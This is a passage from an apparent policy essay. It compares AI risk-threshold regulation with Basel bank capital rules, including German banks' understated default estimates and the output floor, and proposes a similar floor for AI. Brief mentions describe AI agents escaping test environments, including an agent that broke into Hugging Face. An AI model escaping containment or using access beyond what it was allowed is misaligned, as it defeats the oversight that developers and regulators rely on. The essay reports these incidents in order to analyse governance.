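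Chatham House warns that rapid progress on global rules may become feasible only in a crisis. That is a bigger problem for Wagman's plan than for a conventional treaty, because her warning signs are useful only if governments agree on them before the danger is obvious, when they have the least political reason to act. The incidents of 2026 were serious enough to produce the White House accord and a limited deal between Washington and Beijing, but not a common threshold.

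The incident deal could help close that gap if the two governments use it to tell each other about near misses. A report that a Chinese or American agent had escaped its test environment would give both sides evidence of a shared danger before a catastrophe happened. Each government could also compare the other's reports with what its own intelligence agencies know, which is an easy way to learn how far it can trust the other's word.

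## Bank capital rules: an older case of a state minimum and firms' own models

Nobody can yet measure whether a hybrid design for AI prevents catastrophes, because the laws are new and the catastrophes have not happened. Banking has an older arrangement that divides the work similarly and has a record of results. Regulators agreed on an international minimum for the capital banks must hold, and let large banks estimate how risky their own loans were. Researchers could then compare those estimates with what the borrowers did.

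Capital is funding that comes from a bank's owners, such as shares and retained profits. It absorbs losses, so a bank with more of it is less likely to fail. Banks tend to take more risk than is good for society because deposit insurance and expected bailouts shield them from some of the losses if they fail, as Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) explain in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. AI developers would also bear only part of the harm from an attack.

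The minimum standards come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors. The committee cannot enforce them. National authorities write them into their own rules and may set stricter requirements.

### A fixed minimum and a flexible estimate

A bank must hold capital worth at least 8% of its *risk-weighted assets*. Each loan's risk weight is a percentage that reflects how risky the loan is. A €100 million loan with a weight of 100% counts in full and requires €8 million of capital, while one with a weight of 50% requires €4 million.

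Under the first agreement, Basel I (1988), regulators fixed the risk weights for a few broad groups of assets. A loan to a struggling company needed as much capital as a loan to a sound one and earned more interest, so the rule encouraged banks to lend to riskier companies. Basel II (2004) offered large banks an alternative, the internal ratings-based approach. The bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula written by supervisors turns that estimate into a risk weight. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes banks' own measures as primary inputs to the calculation, subject to certain conditions.

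The approach has two versions. In the foundation version, the bank estimates only the probability of default, and supervisors supply the other inputs, such as the share of a loan that the bank would lose after a default. In the advanced version, the bank estimates those inputs too.

The committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) lists the formula's results for loans to companies, assuming a default costs the bank 45% of the loan and the loan has an effective maturity of 2.5 years. The last column multiplies each weight by 8%.

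| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Risk weight | Capital for a €100 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 92.32% | €7.39 million |
| 0.50% | 69.61% | €5.57 million |
| 0.10% | 29.65% | €2.37 million |
| 0.05% | 19.65% | €1.57 million |

If a bank halves its estimate from 1% to 0.5%, it needs about a quarter less capital, although the loan is the same. Halving an estimate of 0.1% saves a third. (Basel II also raised all model-based figures by about 6%, which does not affect these proportions.)

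Small errors in estimated default probabilities are also hard to detect. A bank with 100 borrowers would expect five defaults in five years if the true annual probability were 1%, and two or three if it were 0.5%. Chance could easily account for the difference.

Under these rules, states fixed the minimum and the formula, while each bank supplied the number the result depended on. Supervisors also had to approve each model before a bank could use it to set its capital. Neither the EU's nor California's AI law requires such approval.

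### How German banks used their discretion

Behn and colleagues studied loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012, using a register kept by Germany's central bank. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 adopted the internal ratings approach. These were the largest banks, the only ones that could afford the systems the approach required.

Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time over several years, so a bank's estimates determined its required capital for some loans but not yet for others. The bank reported a probability of default for both groups, which made it possible to compare them. This probability describes the borrower rather than the loan, so two banks lending to the same company should arrive at similar figures.

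| Averages, 2008–2012 | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Loans observed (counted once a year) | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Probability of default the banks reported | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share of loans that defaulted | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks underestimated defaults on loans where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold, and slightly overestimated them on other loans. When Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company in the same year, the default estimates used to set capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than the others. This cut the capital required for a loan to a typical borrower by an eighth or more.

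The gap was widest for the borrowers that looked safest, where a low estimate reduces required capital most under the formula. In the safest quarter of the loans, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted, almost nine times the estimate. In the riskiest quarter, the default rate was only 1.2 times the estimate. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the unsecured part of all the loans. About 70% of the shortfall came from the safest quarter.

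#### Whether banks knew

Some evidence suggests that the banks knew they were understating risk. They charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which is hard to explain if they believed their own estimates. Banks with little spare capital also reported lower probabilities of default than better-capitalised banks for the same company. The evidence on interest rates is weaker than the rest, because Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from repayment records and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

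The error arose in new lending. Banks underestimated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. They did not lower their estimates for existing loans once a model was approved, which supervisors would have noticed. Behn and colleagues suspect that banks stopped recording unfavourable judgements, such as doubts about a company's managers, which affect a model's inputs without changing the model. They stress that they are not alleging fraud.

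There is also an innocent explanation. Several banks may assess the same company honestly, but the one with the most optimistic model is likely to offer the cheapest loan and win the business, so the loan ends up at the bank that most underestimates the risk. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, though they think the interest rates count against it as a full explanation. AI developers could make the same mistake honestly. If ten companies test similar models and one gets an unusually reassuring result, that company will probably release first.

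#### Why approval did not prevent it

Before a bank could use a model to set its capital, it had to show that it had relied on the model internally for at least three years. It then had to validate the model annually. Supervisors still missed the problem because they examined hundreds of models one at a time, so each examination covered few defaults, and because they did not see the interest rates that revealed what the banks were doing. The results are consistent with either regulatory capture or an honest regulator that missed the pattern.

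Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors could have solved the problem by writing the models themselves, because banks would have adapted to those too. This counts against having states fix the shared assumptions behind AI thresholds, but a comparison of the two versions of the approach gives the idea some support. The mismatch between risk weights and losses was worse in the advanced version, where banks controlled more of the inputs. However, from 2010 to 2012 banks understated the probability of default more in the foundation version, where it was the only input they controlled. Fixing some of the inputs seems to have reduced the total error but led banks to understate the remaining one more. The loan sample was too small to establish these differences firmly.

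The study covers one country and a period that included a severe recession. Behn and colleagues do not weigh the harm against the benefits of the extra lending that lower requirements encouraged. They cite three other papers that confirm their findings in different settings.

### Thirty-two banks and the same borrowers

The Basel Committee tested more directly whether banks' models agreed. For its *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), 32 large international banks assessed the same governments, banks and companies.

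The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky each one was. For the most extreme banks, this disagreement could move a reported capital ratio of 10% down to 8% or up to 12%. Most banks fell within a narrower range. A separate comparison of more than 100 banks found that most of the variation in their average risk weights reflected real differences in their assets, so the models were still useful.

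Estimates varied least for companies and most for governments. The committee suggested that this might be partly because defaults are rare, leaving banks little data for estimating either the chance of a default or its cost. AI catastrophes are much rarer than government defaults.

In the German study too, the models that determined capital were slightly better than the others at telling which borrowers would default, even though they underestimated the overall level of defaults. A similar pattern is plausible for AI. Tests may show reliably that one model gives a novice more help with a pathogen than another does, while evaluators still disagree about how much either adds to the risk of an attack. A floor based on an acceptable level of risk requires an estimate of the overall level of risk, which banks were bad at producing.

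### The repair: a limit on how low the estimate can go

Investors and others lost faith in reported capital ratios at the height of the 2008 financial crisis, according to the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017). They had good reason to, because failed institutions had reported capital levels that gave no sign of trouble (*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, 2023).

The Basel Committee did not finish repairing the rules until December 2017. Its *Finalising Basel III* (2017) acknowledges that banks have an incentive to minimise risk weights when their own models set the requirement, and that nobody can model some assets reliably. The committee therefore stopped banks from using internal models for shareholdings and for operational risk (losses from fraud, failed systems and fines). For loans to large companies and financial institutions, it allowed only the foundation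 version. It also set minimum values for the estimates that banks could still make.

The most important change was the *output floor*, which sets a bank's risk-weighted assets at no less than 72.5% of the figure from regulators' standard method, even if the bank's own models give a lower one. For example, if a bank has €10 billion of loans, all with a standard weight of 100%, and its models produce €6 billion of risk-weighted assets, the floor raises that to €7.25 billion. Its minimum capital then rises from €480 million to €580 million. The bank must also publish the standard figure, so outsiders can see how much its models reduce its capital requirement.

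Banks can still underestimate risk under the output floor, but only up to a limit. A bank whose corporate borrowers have a true default probability of 1% could report about 0.55%, hold a fifth less capital than it should, and still be just above the floor. Because the floor applies to the bank's total, a bank can severely understate the risk of one portfolio if its other portfolios make up for it.

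It also penalises banks whose low risk estimates are correct. A bank whose borrowers have a default probability of 0.1% must hold as much capital as if the probability were about 0.55%. It can then switch to riskier companies, up to that probability, without needing more capital, which brings back some of the flaw in Basel I. Regulators may reasonably accept this drawback because they often cannot tell a safe bank from an optimistic one, but banks use it as an argument against the rule.

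Basel II already had a capital floor, but it failed because countries interpreted the rule differently and it depended on Basel I calculations that many banks and governments had stopped making. An output floor works only while someone maintains the standard method used to calculate it.

Basel III also has a backstop that does not depend on risk estimates, including those from banks' own models. The leverage ratio requires an international bank to hold the best-quality capital, known as Tier 1, worth at least 3% of its exposures.

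### Where the output floor stands in 2026

The committee planned to start the output floor at 50% in 2022 and raise it to 72.5% by 2027. It postponed the start by a year because of the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. Eurofi (2026), a European financial think tank, reported that by October 2025 almost all member jurisdictions had adopted the wider agreement and adoption of the output floor was nearly complete.

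Britain published its final rules in January 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027, and the output floor will reach its full level in 2030. The EU has begun to phase in the floor but grants relief until 2033. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) put the eventual rise in EU banks' risk-weighted assets at 8% on average. The €500 billion increase in the headline would require about €40 billion more capital at the 8% minimum capital ratio.

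The US proposal of March 2026 has no general output floor, but it would remove most internal models for credit and operational risk and keep them mainly for market risk. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that this is no precedent for weakening the European rule, since a bank without its own model has no modelled estimate for a floor to limit. The US proposal would limit banks' discretion more than the output floor does, because it would take most of the estimating away from them.

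European banks and some of their supervisors nevertheless see a reason to reopen the question. The American decision left the EU with difficult choices, according to *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026). In October the French supervisor was pressing for permanent changes, which its Finnish and Dutch counterparts resisted (Wilkes, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*, 2026). *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) found that making the temporary relief permanent would reduce capital requirements the most by 2033 of the options under discussion.

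The French argument has some merit. After the period the German study covers, the European Central Bank reviewed banks' models in more than 200 on-site examinations. *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, 2026) reports that a senior French supervisor said on 1 December 2026 that this review and later repairs to credit models had already dealt with the unexplained variation between banks. If that is right, the output floor now mostly penalises safe lending. But the improvement came under close supervision and with the output floor approaching, and banks still have a reason to choose low estimates. CEPS adds that the extra capital is small across the sector and that there is no evidence that capital requirements have constrained lending in the euro area.

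The dispute resembles the one over voluntary AI limits, but between states instead of companies. An international minimum was supposed to stop countries from undercutting one another, yet one large country's departure from it has become an argument for relief in others. Correcting the model-based rules has also been slow. Banks in Germany began using them in 2007, the committee agreed on the output floor ten years later, and the floor will not take full effect for EU banks until 2033.

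### An output floor for AI

Several people have compared AI regulation with banking regulation, and Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, explicitly extends the comparison to banks' internal risk models. He expects developers to manipulate risk measures as banks did, and proposes an equivalent of the output floor for AI models that developers use inside their own companies.

One of his measures multiplies the computing power behind a model by two factors between 0 and 1. The first reflects how autonomously the model can act, and the second how many systems and people it can reach. A higher score would require more testing, stricter isolation or an outside audit. Regulators would publish tables for assigning the factors. Developers would disclose both their own score and the standard one, and auditors could challenge any difference between the two.

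Suppose a developer rates a model's autonomy at 0.5 and its reach at 0.2, so the model counts for 10% of its computing power. If the standard tables give 0.8 and 0.5, it counts for 40%. Mehta does not choose a percentage for AI, but a minimum of 72.5% of the standard figure would raise the developer's figure from 10% to 29%.

The reach factor shows why the standard tables matter. A model confined to a test environment would score almost zero on reach, so Mehta adds a minimum value for any sufficiently capable model. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face would have been such a model, and its developer's assumption about its reach was wrong.

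An output floor could also narrow the tenfold gap between developer A, which expected five attempted attacks a year, and developer B, which expected one every two years. If the standard calculation assumed five a year, a floor of 72.5% would require B to assume at least about 3.6. B could then allow an uplift of 1 in 72,500 per attempt, compared with 1 in 100,000 for A, reducing the gap to a factor of 1.4.

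Banks had a standard calculation, Basel I, for almost two decades before regulators let them use their own. In AI, developers' methods came first, and no regulator has a standard one. The published estimates for cyberattacks might be a starting point for a standard method. No comparable estimates exist for biological weapons, so a minimum set as a percentage of a standard estimate would not constrain developers there.

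Regulators could adopt the method of the 2013 exercise sooner by giving several developers the same model and test results and asking each to estimate the added risk. The German comparison suggests a second test, in which evaluators assess the same model once when a release depends on the result and once when nothing does. Both tests could be run before any catastrophe, and the EU's AI Office could begin by using its powers to demand information.

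### Where AI differs from lending

The German findings depended on thousands of defaults. Among the loans that determined capital, the banks' estimates implied about 4,200 defaults over the five years, but about 6,200 occurred. Even in the safest quarter of loans, more than 300 defaulted, though the banks had expected fewer than 40. A developer that put its yearly risk of causing a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 when the true risk was 1 in 10,000 would be making an error about as large as the one in the safest quarter, but it would take 10,000 years on average for a catastrophe to occur and reveal it.

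Errors also do less harm in banking. Capital can cover a loss from any cause, including one that the bank's model left out, and a central bank can lend to the surviving banks. An AI filter that blocks questions about pathogens offers no protection once someone has made the pathogen. Mehta points out that AI has no equivalent of emergency lending, and that lenders and investors do not continually reprice a developer's risk as they do a bank's. He accepts that ratios and buffers might make AI governance look rigorous and so give false assurance, so he proposes treating the measures as provisional and testing them in exercises.

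Bank supervisors also have much stronger powers than the EU's AI Office. A bank needs a licence to operate and approval for its own risk models, and the European Central Bank put about 100 staff on its review of those models alone. The AI Office had about 40 safety staff in mid-2026 and does not approve AI models before release. German banks still understated their risks, even though bank supervision is stricter and their supervisors had years of data on loan losses.

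Another difference is that, according to Mehta, AI capabilities advance over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last several years. Banks lent for ten years under rules that supervisors increasingly knew to be flawed, from the start of Basel II in Germany until the agreement on the output floor. A developer could release many generations of models in that time.
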